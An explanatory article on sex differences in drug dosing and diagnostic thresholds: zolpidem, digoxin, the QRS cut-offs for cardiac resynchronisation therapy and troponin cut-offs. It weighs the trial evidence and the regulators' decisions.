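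Much of the disagreement is about what a non-significant result means. If exposure varies by about 40% among people of the same sex, a study with 15 women and 15 men has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 25%. Five small studies that found no significant adjusted difference are therefore weak evidence that the difference is zero.

Greenblatt's position is unclear. According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, body weight did not explain the difference in clearance, and *Gender differences in pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics of zolpidem following sublingual administration*, an earlier paper from the group, found that it explained only part of the difference. Yet Zhao and colleagues quote the 2019 paper as saying that "body weight, not sex, is the independent biological variable".

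Weight probably explains only part of the difference, so prescribing by weight would not have replaced the FDA's rule. The remaining cause seems to fade with age. The FDA reports that sex does not affect zolpidem levels in elderly patients, for whom the recommended dose was already 5 mg. On the 6.25 mg extended-release tablet, about 10% of older women and 10% of older men were above the limit.

### Did the higher levels do harm?

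The strongest objection to the FDA's decision is that nobody has shown that the higher drug levels harmed women. Greenblatt and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that women did worse than men on the same dose in some laboratory studies, but that eight hours after taking zolpidem, people performed no differently from those on placebo. On-road driving studies found no impairment in either sex eight hours after a 10 mg dose, and no clinical trial had found a sex difference in side effects. They conclude that the lower dose has no scientific support and may leave women with untreated insomnia, which has its own dangers.

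Blood levels alone also poorly explain the results of Transcept's tests of mental speed. In the digit symbol substitution test, people match symbols to numbers as fast as they can. Women slowed down more than men in one study but not in two others, and the people with the most zolpidem in their blood did not do worst. The FDA answered that no one had validated this test as a measure of fitness to drive.

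Coe's dissertation on sedatives and driving, however, found that volunteers in a simulator were impaired for 8.5 hours after taking 10 mg of zolpidem at bedtime, to a degree comparable with the legal limit for alcohol, and were not fully aware of it. Patients who feel awake have less reason to avoid driving.

Most of the reassuring studies also compared averages, whereas the FDA was concerned about a minority. If 15% of women are above the limit, a study with 20 women will include about three of them. Even if those three drive badly, the other 17 can keep the average close to normal. The FDA had grounds for caution, but it had no count of women injured and inferred the risk from how the dose affects blood levels and how blood levels affect driving.

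The FDA had received about 700 reports of impaired driving or road accidents involving zolpidem, but explained that it could not use them to set the dose because they often left out how much the person had taken and when, whether alcohol was involved, and what the blood level was. Yet popular accounts often say that crashes or emergency-room visits by women led to the dose change, and Zhao and colleagues found the same claim in several scientific journal papers. Officials at the National Institutes of Health nonetheless cited the zolpidem decision when arguing for a policy on studying sex as a biological variable in animal and cell research.

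### Why Europe kept 10 mg

European regulators examined the same question in 2013 and 2014 and left the adult dose at 10 mg for both sexes. They looked for evidence that 5 mg works as well in women as 10 mg does in men, as expected if women get more of the drug from each pill. In the trial of 462 volunteers, 5 mg shortened the time to fall asleep by only about 3 minutes compared with placebo in either sex, which was not statistically significant. The 10 mg dose shortened it by 8 minutes in women and 10 minutes in men.

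The trial of 114 patients with insomnia gave mixed results. On the second night, women fell asleep 17 minutes faster on 5 mg than on placebo and 9 minutes faster on 10 mg, which would favour the lower dose. By the eighth night, the higher dose did better, with women falling asleep 19 minutes faster on 5 mg and 33 minutes faster on 10 mg. All these estimates were very uncertain. For 5 mg on the second night, the confidence interval ran from 18 minutes slower to 52 minutes faster.

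The European Medicines Agency concluded that 5 mg was not reliably effective. It feared that people who could not sleep would take another pill during the night and be more dangerous on the road in the morning. It told patients to take a single dose at bedtime and warned that the risk rises if they drive within eight hours of taking it. One committee member, from France, dissented. She cited the FDA's figures and argued that even if 5 mg works less well on average, it works for some people, so doctors could start there and increase the dose if necessary.

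The FDA and the European regulators both accepted that women's exposure was about 45% higher than men's. The FDA gave more weight to the people with the highest drug levels, while the European regulators gave more weight to how well the average patient slept. The American label largely avoids this conflict by making 5 mg a starting dose, and the same reasoning would support starting men on 5 mg too.

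In January 2014 Health Canada changed the recommended starting dose of Sublinox, a zolpidem tablet that dissolves under the tongue, to 5 mg for women and either 5 or 10 mg for men. Greenblatt and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that no regulator other than the FDA has taken similar action. Zhao and colleagues name Canada as the exception.

### Digoxin and the risk of death

The sex difference in zolpidem blood levels is well established, but whether it causes harm is uncertain. For digoxin, researchers first saw a possible sex difference in deaths and then had to work out whether blood levels explained it.

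Digoxin makes the heart beat more strongly, but a harmful dose is not much larger than a useful one. In the Digitalis Investigation Group trial, whose main results were published in 1997, researchers gave digoxin or a placebo to 6,800 people with heart failure whose hearts pumped out an abnormally low share of their blood with each beat, and followed them for about three years on average. Digoxin reduced hospital admissions for worsening heart failure but had no effect on deaths. Of the patients on digoxin, 34.8% died, compared with 35.1% of those on placebo.

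Only 1,519 of the participants, or 22%, were women. Rathore, Wang and Krumholz (2002), in *Sex-Based Differences in the Effect of Digoxin for the Treatment of Heart Failure*, went back to the data and separated the deaths by sex:

| | Died on digoxin | Died on placebo | Difference (from unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.1% | 28.9% | 4.2 points higher |
| Men | 35.2% | 36.9% | 1.6 points lower |

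The effect of digoxin therefore differed between the sexes by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 11.1; p = 0.034 for interaction). After adjustment for other differences between patients, women on digoxin had a 23% higher risk of death than women on placebo (p = 0.014 for interaction).

Rathore and colleagues used the right test, but they chose the question after the trial had ended, so a p-value of 0.034 is not strong evidence. With women making up 22% of the participants, the variance of the estimated sex difference is nearly six times that of the overall effect. A trial of this size and mix had an 80% chance of detecting a sex difference only if the true difference was about eight percentage points, so the 5.8-point estimate is probably too high.

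If the 4.2-point increase in women was real, digoxin caused about 32 extra deaths among the 755 women who took it. The overall death rate did not rise because the trial included many more men, whose death rate was slightly lower on digoxin.

### A blood-level explanation

A month into the trial, the median blood level of digoxin was 0.9 ng/mL in women and 0.8 in men, even though the researchers had used sex, age, weight and kidney function to choose each patient's dose.

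Rathore, Curtis and colleagues (2003) then examined the men alone in *Association of Serum Digoxin Concentration and Outcomes in Patients With Heart Failure*. Among men with serum digoxin levels of 0.5 to 0.8 ng/mL, 29.9% died, a lower rate than on placebo. Among those with levels of 1.2 ng/mL or above, 48.0% died. Too much digoxin seemed to be dangerous for men as well, but the trial's average for men did not show this.

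Adams, Patterson and colleagues (2005) did a similar analysis that included the women. Women with digoxin blood levels between 1.2 and 2.0 ng/mL had about a one-third higher risk of death than women on placebo, while those with levels between 0.5 and 0.9 had no increase. The relation between blood level and death did not differ significantly between women and men. On this account, the higher risk arose because some women had too much digoxin, not because the drug is inherently more dangerous to women.

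This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because researchers randomly assigned patients to digoxin or placebo, not to a high or low blood level. Failing kidneys clear digoxin slowly, and people with failing kidneys are more likely to die for other reasons. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. The gap between women's and men's median levels was also just 0.1 ng/mL, which seems small for a 5.8-point difference in the effect on deaths, and chance may well have contributed to that difference.

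The uncertainty matters less for treatment than it might seem, because doctors can measure digoxin in a patient's blood, and American heart-failure guidelines came to recommend a level of 0.5 to 0.9 ng/mL for both sexes.

### How typical are these drugs?

Many writers treat zolpidem as a visible example of a much larger problem. Zucker and Prendergast (2020), in *Sex differences in pharmacokinetics predict adverse drug reactions in women*, note that women experience adverse drug reactions nearly twice as often as men. They searched more than 5,000 articles for significant sex differences in how the body handles a drug. *Redesigning medicine*, a 2025 review, cites their main result, that 76 of 86 drugs had higher values in women for measures such as blood concentration or elimination time.

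Zucker and Prendergast collected drugs for which someone had already published a significant sex difference, so their count of 76 out of 86 drugs with higher levels in women shows the usual direction of a difference, not how common differences are. *Redesigning medicine* also reports that 31% of the drugs in a review of FDA evaluations from 1994 to 2000 showed significant sex differences of this kind, which is a better guide to frequency. Even a significant difference may be too small to require a different dose.

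Zucker and Prendergast also argue that these differences predict which sex will have more adverse reactions. Among the 59 drugs for which they had data on reactions, the sex with the higher drug values also had more reactions in 88% of cases. But nearly all of that success came from drugs with higher values in women, 96% of which caused more reactions in women. When men had the higher values, they had more reactions only 29% of the time. Those percentages fit 52 drugs with higher values in women and seven with higher values in men. Guessing "women" every time, regardless of blood levels, would have been right for about 50 of the 52 and as many as five of the seven. That is up to 93% of the 59 drugs, compared with 88% for the prediction from blood levels.

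So something other than drug exposure may be producing much of the pattern, and the most obvious explanation is that women take more medicines. A count of adverse reactions is the number of users multiplied by the risk per user, and only the risk per user bears on whether the dose is wrong. The same issue affects GAO's widely repeated finding that eight of ten drugs withdrawn from the American market between 1997 and 2000 had posed greater health risks to women. GAO noted that four of the eight may have done so because doctors prescribed them more often to women.

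The most basic problem with raw counts of adverse event reports is that they don't account for how many women and men use each drug. Rushovich and colleagues (2023) adjusted for this in *Adverse Drug Events by Sex After Adjusting for Baseline Rates of Drug Use*, and much of women's apparent excess shrank. The adjustment doesn't correct for the possibility that women are more likely to see a doctor or report a side effect, and particular drugs may still carry a higher risk per user for women.

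Zolpidem shows how much the adjustment can matter. The European regulator examined 206 reports of impaired driving at the 10 mg dose, 49.0% from women and 49.5% from men. Women received about 65% of zolpidem prescriptions in Germany, France and Britain. If their share of 10 mg users worldwide was similar, the rate of reports per female user was a little over half the rate per male user (49.0/65 against 49.5/35). This does not show that zolpidem is safer for women, because men may drive more, and a larger share of the women may have been taking 5 mg. But the reports do not support the belief that women on the old dose were crashing more often than men.

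## A heart device whose eligibility rule came from mostly male trials

Cardiac resynchronisation therapy (CRT) treats heart failure with a type of pacemaker. Doctors decide who should get it largely from one measurement on an electrocardiogram, and for years the threshold for the strongest recommendation was the same for women and men. This threshold probably kept some women from a treatment that would have helped them, whereas the uniform dose of zolpidem gave many women more of the drug than they needed.

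In a healthy heart, an electrical signal travels down two bundles of fibres and reaches both lower chambers, the ventricles, at almost the same time, so they contract together. In left bundle branch block, the signal cannot take its usual route to the left ventricle and spreads slowly through the muscle instead. Some parts of the left ventricle's wall then contract later than others, and the heart pumps less efficiently.

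The signal's passage through the ventricles appears on an electrocardiogram as a spike called the QRS complex. Its width, the *QRS duration*, is usually about 80 to 100 milliseconds (ms) in a healthy adult and at least 120 ms in full left bundle branch block. A CRT device sends timed pulses to both ventricles so they contract together again. Many models also include a defibrillator, which can stop a dangerous heart rhythm with a shock.

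### How the line came to be 150 milliseconds

The early CRT trials admitted patients with a QRS of at least 120 or 130 ms. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the benefit was clearer in people with left bundle branch block and grew as the QRS widened. Guideline writers therefore reserved their strongest recommendation, class I, for patients with left bundle branch block and a QRS of 150 ms or more. They gave a weaker recommendation, class IIa (treatment is reasonable), for those with a QRS of 120 to 149 ms.

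Women made up only about 20% of the participants in these trials. Their share was 25% in MADIT-CRT and 17% in RAFT, two of the largest, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's pacing guideline (Chung et al., 2023). The guideline also cites two meta-analyses that found no benefit below 150 ms in any of five trials, but those averages come mostly from men.

Women's QRS is normally 4 to 10 ms shorter than men's (van Pelt, Erzeel and colleagues, 2026, *Resynchronising care*). A woman whose QRS reaches 150 ms therefore has a proportionally larger delay than a man with the same reading, and her heart may have been beating out of step for some time before she meets the criterion.

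### What the FDA found in 4,076 patients

In 2014 Robbert Zusterzeel and colleagues at the FDA combined individual patient records from three trials, which the agency held from an application to approve CRT devices. MDedge's *Women benefit from CRT at shorter QRS durations* (2014) lists 1,820 patients from MADIT-CRT, 1,663 from RAFT and 593 from REVERSE. Most had mild heart failure. The researchers compared patients who received CRT with a defibrillator to patients who received only a defibrillator, over up to three years.

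The pooled data covered 878 women and 3,198 men. Women with CRT had a 60% lower rate of heart failure events or death than women without it, while the reduction in men was 26%. But the women and men tended to have different kinds of heart disease. *CRT May Benefit Women More Than Men* (CardioSource WorldNews Interventions, 2014) reports that 85% of the women and 68% of the men had left bundle branch block, which responds better to CRT. Blocked arteries caused heart failure in 33% of the women and 67% of the men.

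The FDA team then looked only at patients with left bundle branch block and divided them by QRS duration. Neither sex benefited below 130 ms and both did at 150 ms or more. Between those values, the results for women and men were far apart:

| Left bundle branch block, QRS 130–149 ms | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Women: heart failure event or death | 0.24 (0.11–0.53) | 23 points |
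| Men: heart failure event or death | 0.85 (0.60–1.21) | 4 points |
| Women: death alone | 0.24 (0.06–0.89) | 9 points |
| Men: death alone | 0.86 (0.49–1.52) | 2 points |

A hazard ratio is the rate of an event with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so 0.24 means a 76% lower rate. An absolute difference of 23 percentage points means the device prevented a heart failure event or death in about one woman in four.

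The intervals also show how few events lie behind these numbers. The variance of the logarithm of a hazard ratio is roughly

$$\frac{1}{d_1} + \frac{1}{d_0}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the numbers of events with and without the treatment. An interval from 0.11 to 0.53 implies a variance of about 0.16, which would fit some 8 events among women with CRT and 28 among women without it. Together with the 23-point difference, this suggests a subgroup of around 200 women. The result for death alone probably rests on about a dozen deaths.

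The ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.24/0.85 = 0.28 (95% confidence interval about 0.12 to 0.67, interaction test p-value near 0.004). The difference in heart failure events or death is therefore unlikely to be chance alone, although the researchers examined several QRS bands and the most striking one probably exaggerates the effect. The evidence is much weaker for death alone, with a p-value of about 0.09.

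The FDA analysis also did not show that CRT fails in men at 130 to 149 ms. The interval for men runs from a 40% reduction to a 21% increase, so a moderate benefit is quite possible.

Combining the two estimates without regard to sex gives a hazard ratio of about 0.69, with women contributing only about a sixth of the weight. This figure would understate the benefit for women and may overstate it for men.

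### Why one trial was not enough

The largest of the three trials, MADIT-CRT, had already found a larger benefit in women. Van Pelt and colleagues report that CRT reduced heart failure events or death by 69% in women and 28% in men in that trial, with a significant interaction between sex and treatment. Among patients with a QRS of 130 to 149 ms, the reduction was 70% in women, while there was no reduction in men.

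But that finding came from a subgroup of one trial, and two other trials, CARE-HF and COMPANION, had shown similar benefits in both sexes. Women made up 28% and 32% of their participants. With so few women, any one trial's estimate of a sex difference is imprecise, and restricting the comparison to one QRS band makes it less precise by excluding most of the patients. MADIT-CRT supplied about half of the women in the FDA's data. A trial with half the FDA's data would have had only about an even chance of detecting a sex difference as large as the one the FDA found at QRS durations of 130 to 149 ms.

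Researchers could not fill the gap by combining published results either, because every trial would have to report the same subgroups. Chung and colleagues note that most trials did not report hazard ratios for all QRS durations. A given QRS duration also did not always mean true left bundle branch block. The FDA had a record for each patient, so it could select by sex, type of block and QRS duration at once, and apply the same 10 ms bands to all three trials. Women with a QRS of 130 to 139 ms had an 85% reduction in heart failure events or death, and those at 140 to 149 ms had a 69% reduction.

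FDA guidance calls for each company to report its own device trial by sex. Those reports alone would not have produced this result, because each would have been too imprecise. The FDA had received data from all the trials and could combine them, which the sponsors had no particular reason to do. But pooling cannot add women whom the trials never enrolled, and the pooled data are still limited by the trials' entry rules. The three trials, for instance, provide little evidence about severe heart failure.

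### Is it sex or size?

Women are shorter than men on average and have smaller hearts. An electrical signal takes less time to cross a small ventricle, so a QRS of 140 ms indicates a more serious delay in a small heart than in a large one. If heart size explains the whole difference between the sexes, guidelines should adjust the cut-off for size, and the current cut-off also excludes some short men who could benefit from the device.

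*The interaction of sex, height, and QRS duration* (2018) supports this explanation. It pooled individual records for 794 women and 2,702 men from five trials. Women tended to benefit more from CRT, but sex no longer independently predicted the benefit once the analysis included height, QRS duration, heart size and the cause of the heart failure. Height and QRS duration predicted CRT's effect on the combined outcome of death or a first hospital admission for heart failure, but only QRS duration predicted its effect on death alone.

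A larger analysis points the other way. *Relationship between sex, body size, and cardiac resynchronization therapy benefit* (Friedman, Olivas-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) pooled seven trials that included 1,439 women and, almost certainly, 4,189 men. Its abstract gives 5,628 as the number of men, but a later review, *Predictors of Favourable Response to Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy* (2026), describes 5,628 patients in total, 25.6% of them women, which matches the count of 1,439.

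CRT lowered the rate of heart failure admission or death by 46% in women (hazard ratio 0.54, 95% credible interval 0.42 to 0.70) and by 23% in men (0.77, 0.66 to 0.89; interaction p = 0.009). The benefit began at a QRS duration of about 126 ms in women and 145 ms in men. For death alone, it began at about 137 ms in women and 164 ms in men.

Friedman and colleagues then divided each patient's QRS duration by height, body surface area or the diameter of the left ventricle. This narrowed the gap between women's and men's thresholds for heart failure admission or death, but not for death alone. Body size also did not explain why women benefited more. The researchers found sex differences only among patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries, so size is not the only factor. These patients tend to have less scarring, and van Pelt and colleagues cite work in which the women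 among them had much smaller scars than the men.

The two analyses can disagree partly because sex and height are hard to separate. In Friedman and colleagues' data, the middle half of the women were between 1.57 and 1.65 m tall and the middle half of the men between 1.70 and 1.80 m. With so few tall women and short men, the data provide little information about which variable matters, and modest differences in the choice of trials can change the answer. The 2018 result that sex was not an independent predictor also means only that the analysis did not detect an independent effect, in a sample with roughly half as many women.

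Height alone may explain much of the difference between women's and men's QRS thresholds for benefit from CRT. Chung and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which CRT cut the event rate by at least 20% once the QRS reached 120 ms in patients up to 152 cm tall, 135 ms in those up to 165 cm and 149 ms in those up to 181 cm. Interpolating between these points gives a threshold of about 132 ms for a woman of 162 cm and about 144 ms for a man of 175 cm, the median heights in Friedman and colleagues' data. That 12 ms gap is nearly two-thirds of the 19 ms gap between the sexes in Friedman and colleagues' analysis, but the comparison is rough because the two studies defined the start of benefit differently.

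Heart volume may be a better measure than height. *Heart Size Difference Drives Sex-Specific Response to Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy* (2024) examined 3,739 CRT patients, 28% of them women. The full left ventricle held an average of 176 mL in women and 228 mL in men, but women's QRS was only 5 ms shorter. The delay relative to heart size was therefore greater in women, and 70% of them responded to the treatment, compared with 57% of men. Among patients without blocked arteries, this relative delay predicted response, but sex did not. Because everyone in the study had CRT, the results cannot separate the effect of the device from a better outlook that women might have had anyway.

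*In Silico Trials for Sex-Specific patient Inclusion Criteria in Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy* (2025) simulated left bundle branch block in the hearts of nearly 3,000 people. The usual QRS criteria missed too many women with the block. Dividing QRS duration by heart volume reduced the sex gap but selected more people without the block. Dividing it by height removed the gap without that increase.

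For now, the evidence best supports a rule that uses both sex and height. Randomised comparisons support a lower cut-off for women, which is easy to apply, and a height adjustment would extend it to short men. Chung and colleagues cite evidence that men in the shortest third, with a median height of 168 cm, may benefit even below 130 ms. A rule based on height alone would ignore the part of women's advantage that size has not explained, including their lower threshold for preventing death.

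### Nine years to a new recommendation

The Heart Rhythm Society and its Asian-Pacific and Latin American counterparts changed their recommendation in 2023, nine years after the FDA analysis. Their guideline (Chung and colleagues) gave CRT a class I recommendation at 120 to 149 ms for patients with left bundle branch block and "select characteristics (eg, female sex)". The recommendation for other patients in that range stayed at class IIa. The wording allows clinicians to consider height but sets no height cut-off.

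Chung and colleagues set a lower cutoff than the FDA evidence supports. The FDA had found no benefit below 130 ms, and they acknowledge that data on patients between 120 and 129 ms are very limited. They debated that range over several rounds before agreeing to include it, but still assigned the highest grade of evidence to the whole band.

In Japan, the *JCS/JHRS 2024 Guideline Focused Update on Management of Cardiac Arrhythmias* cites the FDA analysis and recommends CRT more strongly for women (class I) than for men (class IIa) at a QRS of 120 to 149 ms. European guidelines have changed less. In April 2026, van Pelt and colleagues wrote that guidelines, with few exceptions, still make no separate recommendation for women. The European Society of Cardiology published a new heart failure guideline that August, and none of its 39 new recommendations, as listed by Guideline Central (2026),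 sets a CRT threshold by sex. One suggests planning for CRT early in patients with left bundle branch block and a QRS of at least 150 ms.

Trial designers have also begun to use different cut-offs for women and men. AdaptResponse, a trial of about 3,800 people with left bundle branch block, admitted women from 130 ms and men from 140 ms, and 43% of its participants were women. It compared two ways of programming CRT, so it could not test whether women at 130 ms do better with the device than without it. Testing that would require withholding CRT from women for whom some guidelines now strongly recommend it, so the old trials' records are hard to replace.

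There is little sign so far that more women are getting the device. *Sex and Heart Failure Treatment Prescription and Adherence* describes American registry data on 311,009 CRT implants between 2006 and 2012. Women received 30% of them, and sex disparities grew over the period. The 30% share alone does not prove undertreatment, because fewer women than men have the kind of heart failure that CRT treats. But women in a Swedish registry were also less likely to receive CRT, and van Pelt and colleagues report that as many as two-thirds of eligible patients are never referred, and that referral rates are even lower among women.

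Both registries predate the 2023 guideline. More recent European figures cover defibrillators in general, including those combined with CRT. *Sex-specific trends in ventricular arrhythmias among European implantable cardioverter-defibrillator recipients* (2026) reports that 300 of 2,184 recipients (13.7%) were women, and that their share stayed low across the implantation periods studied. A lower cut-off can help only women whose doctors refer them for assessment.

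## Heart attack tests: one cut-off or two, and risk scores rebuilt for women

Emergency doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Most hospitals have used the same cut-off for women and men, although healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men. A woman's troponin level during a heart attack may therefore stay below a cut-off that a man with similar damage would exceed.

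Doctors call a troponin level above the cut-off *myocardial injury*, or heart injury. That alone does not mean a heart attack, because kidney disease, heart failure and severe infections can also raise troponin. To diagnose a heart attack, doctors also need to see the level rise or fall between tests, along with symptoms, changes on the electrocardiogram or other signs that the heart muscle is short of blood.

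### A cut-off taken from healthy people

Researchers usually choose a cut-off by checking which value best separates people with a disease from people without it. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*, the current international standard, that this is impossible for troponin because no gold standard for heart attacks is independent of troponin. Researchers instead measure troponin in healthy people and put the cut-off at the 99th percentile, the level that only one in 100 of them exceeds. Most blood tests use the 97.5th percentile, but a stricter limit makes sense for troponin because so many other conditions raise it.

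The first troponin tests usually detected no troponin in healthy people, so they could not show whether normal levels differed between women and men. According to *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, high-sensitivity tests detect it in more than half of healthy people, and the newest ones in almost all. With most of these tests, the 99th percentile among healthy people is markedly lower in women than in men, probably in part because women have smaller hearts.

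For a high-sensitivity test made by Abbott, the limit that 1% of healthy people exceed is about 16 nanograms per litre (ng/L) for women, 34 for men and 26 for both together. More than 1% of healthy men are therefore above 26. If half of the healthy reference group are women, the shares of women and men above 26 must average 1%. So if 1.8% of the men are above it, only 0.2% of the women are, and nine in ten of the healthy people above the shared cut-off are men.

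The healthy reference group is the training population for this cut-off, and in this example half of it is women. Recruiting more women would lower the pooled limit but make it less suitable for men. The remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each sex from the existing data.

### What happened when Scottish hospitals switched

High-STEACS was the first randomised trial to put separate cut-offs for women and men into everyday use. Lee, Ferry and colleagues analysed its results by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2019). The trial included 48,282 patients, 47% of them women, who came to 10 Scottish hospitals with suspected acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and the unstable chest pain that can precede them.

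For at least six months, doctors at each hospital saw only the results of an older troponin test with a single cut-off. The hospitals then switched to the high-sensitivity test, with cut-offs of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. Random allocation determined which hospitals switched early and which switched late. Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout, so the researchers knew whom each test would have flagged. Two physicians reviewed the records of everyone above the new cut-offs and decided what had caused the heart injury, and a third settled disagreements.

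| | Women: old test → new test | Rise | Men: old test → new test | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any heart injury | 3,521 → 4,991 | 42% | 5,068 → 5,369 | 6% |
| Type 1 heart attack | 1,609 → 2,010 | 25% | 2,904 → 3,018 | 4% |
| Type 2 heart attack | 505 → 700 | 39% | 515 → 560 | 9% |
| Heart injury, no heart attack | 1,000 → 1,673 | 67% | 1,014 → 1,137 | 12% |

A type 1 heart attack usually begins when a fatty deposit in a coronary artery ruptures and a clot forms. In type 2, another illness leaves the heart muscle short of oxygen. (Lee and colleagues give the rise in type 1 heart attacks among men as 6%, but their counts work out at 4%.)

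The new test added 1,470 women, and the physicians could agree on a diagnosis for 1,270 of them. Only 401 of those, or 32%, had a type 1 heart attack, the kind that stents and anti-clotting drugs mainly treat. More than half had no heart attack. The 42% rise is therefore not the share of heart attacks that doctors had been missing in women.

The trial also changed the test and the cut-offs at the same time. The old cut-off was 40 ng/L at seven hospitals and 50 ng/L at three, so the switch lowered the limit by at least 60% for women but by no more than about 32% for men. This explains much of the difference between 42% and 6%. At least 569 of the 1,470 added women had levels above 26 ng/L, so the new test would have flagged them even with a uniform cut-off at that level. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that High-STEACS did not compare one cut-off with two on the same test.

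The trial does show that the added women were at risk. Within a year, 13% of them had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 14% of the added men and 2–3% of patients without heart injury. The rate was about 13% for the added women whether their level was between 16 and 26 ng/L or above 26 ng/L.

### More diagnoses, but no better outcomes

After the switch, doctors still treated women with heart injury about half as often as men. They gave 15% of the women and 34% of the men a stent or bypass surgery, and newly prescribed statins to 16% and 26%. Part of this gap is appropriate, since more of the women had heart injury without a heart attack, for which there is no proven treatment of this kind. But a gap remained among patients with type 1 heart attacks:

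| Type 1 heart attack, after the switch | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiogram (X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 53% | 73% |
| Stent or bypass surgery | 35% | 57% |
| Two anti-platelet drugs | 54% | 67% |
| New statin prescription | 31% | 41% |
| New beta-blocker prescription | 33% | 42% |

Women with heart injury were on average seven years older than the men, but age does not explain the whole gap in treatment, because women under the median age of 73 also received less treatment than men under 73.

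Treatment increased after the switch. Among all patients with heart injury, the share who had an angiogram rose from 18% to 26% in women and from 38% to 46% in men. The new test identified very few additional men with heart injury, yet their angiogram rate rose by the same eight points as women's, so some of the increase probably came from a general change in practice during the trial rather than from the women's cut-off.

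Outcomes for women did not improve. Before the switch, 18% of women with heart injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, and 17% did afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33). For men it was 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01), and the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 for interaction).

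This result does not rule out a useful benefit for the women whom only the new test identified. They accounted for 195 of the 857 heart attacks and deaths among women with heart injury. The old test had already identified the other women, so a new cut-off could do little for them. If better treatment had prevented a quarter of those 195 events, the total would have fallen by only about 6%. The hazard ratio would then be about 0.94, which is within the confidence interval.

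Lee and colleagues consider undertreatment perhaps the most important explanation. Another possible explanation is that some treatments help women less. Men who received a stent or bypass had about half the odds of a later heart attack or cardiovascular death compared with men who did not (odds ratio 0.51). Among women, the odds were only slightly lower with treatment (0.90), and the difference between the sexes was significant. Statins and beta-blockers had similar associations in both sexes. But doctors chose whom to treat, and adjustment may not have removed the differences between treated and untreated patients, so the comparison is a weak reason to withhold stents from women.

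Sharonne Hayes, a Mayo Clinic cardiologist who co-wrote an editorial on the study, argued in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury* that a better test achieves nothing if doctors ignore its results. She favours protocols that specify the next steps after a high reading, so that doctors cannot explain it away. Lee emphasised education for doctors and patients. Protocols seem more promising, because Scottish doctors already had the new results and still investigated women less often.

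A low troponin reading can lead doctors to stop investigating too early. *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) describes Karen Humphrey, who went to hospital in British Columbia at 47 with squeezing chest pain. Doctors considered her troponin too low for a heart attack, and some questioned whether she needed an angiogram. She insisted on having one, and it revealed a 90% blockage in one artery. The article does not give her troponin level, so it is unclear whether a women's cut-off would have changed the decision.

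Some differences in care between women and men are not undertreatment. In a large American emergency cohort that ReachMD describes, hospitals admitted 30.2% of women and 36.0% of men within 30 days. Those figures imply an odds ratio of 0.77. Adjusting for heart disease and the first troponin result raised it to 0.93 (0.88 to 0.98), so those two factors explained most of the gap. But the adjustment may hide some undertreatment. If a troponin result of 20 ng/L is more serious for a woman than for a man, comparing women and men with the same result makes the women look healthier than they are.

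### The case for a single cut-off

In *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, Bima and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 patients with suspected heart attacks, 34% of them women. Using the same Abbott test, they compared a uniform cut-off of 26.2 ng/L with separate cut-offs of 15.6 ng/L for women and 34.2 ng/L for men, a comparison missing from High-STEACS. Two cardiologists decided each patient's final diagnosis twice, once under each rule.

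With the uniform cut-off, the first blood test flagged 77% of women and 79% of men who had a heart attack, and correctly cleared 93% and 94% of those who had not. Separate cut-offs raised sensitivity to 85% in women and lowered it to 74% in men. Bima and colleagues concluded that separate cut-offs had created a disparity where there was almost none. Their percentages imply roughly the following results for the first test:

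| Per 1,000 patients of that sex | Heart attacks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Women, cut-off 26 ng/L | 110 | 60 |
| Women, cut-off 16 ng/L | 126 | 77 |
| Men, cut-off 26 ng/L | 148 | 49 |
| Men, cut-off 34 ng/L | 136 | 41 |

For women, the lower cut-off flags about one more heart attack for each extra false alarm, a trade-off many doctors would accept. Few of these heart attacks would go undiagnosed with either cut-off, because doctors repeat the test and troponin usually keeps rising. Using separate cut-offs for women and men changed the final diagnosis of only 27 patients (0.4%), adding a heart attack diagnosis for 12 women and removing one for 15 men.

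Twelve more diagnoses on top of 348 is a 3% rise in women, far below the 25% rise in type 1 heart attacks in High-STEACS. The two studies had different baselines, since the Scottish hospitals had been using an older test with a cut-off of 40 or 50 ng/L. For a hospital that already uses a high-sensitivity test with a uniform limit of 26, the 3% figure is probably the better guide.

The two sides also define equal treatment differently. Setting each sex's cut-off at its own 99th percentile gives healthy women and men the same chance of a false alarm. Bima and colleagues wanted equal sensitivity and specificity among patients who arrive with symptoms, and the uniform cut-off came closer to that. But their study cannot settle whether the 12 women really had heart attacks, because each set of diagnoses depended on the cut-off being tested.

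Later outcomes provide a check that does not depend on the diagnosis. *Sex Differences in the Prognostic Value of Circulating Biomarkers in Patients Presenting* with acute chest pain compared outcomes in patients above and below a uniform troponin limit. With one type of test, the hazard ratio for being above the limit was 3.1 in women and 1.8 in men. A limit set too high for women would be expected to produce this difference, because only the sicker women would exceed it. But the difference remained when separate limits were used for women and men, so the height of the cut-off cannot be the only reason.

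A single cut-off seems to work well for ruling out a heart attack. MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (2024) reports a study of patients with possible heart attacks in which a cut-off of 5 ng/L was safe and effective in both sexes. That is far below either sex's 99th percentile, so the dispute over separate cut-offs for men and women mainly affects patients with slightly raised levels.

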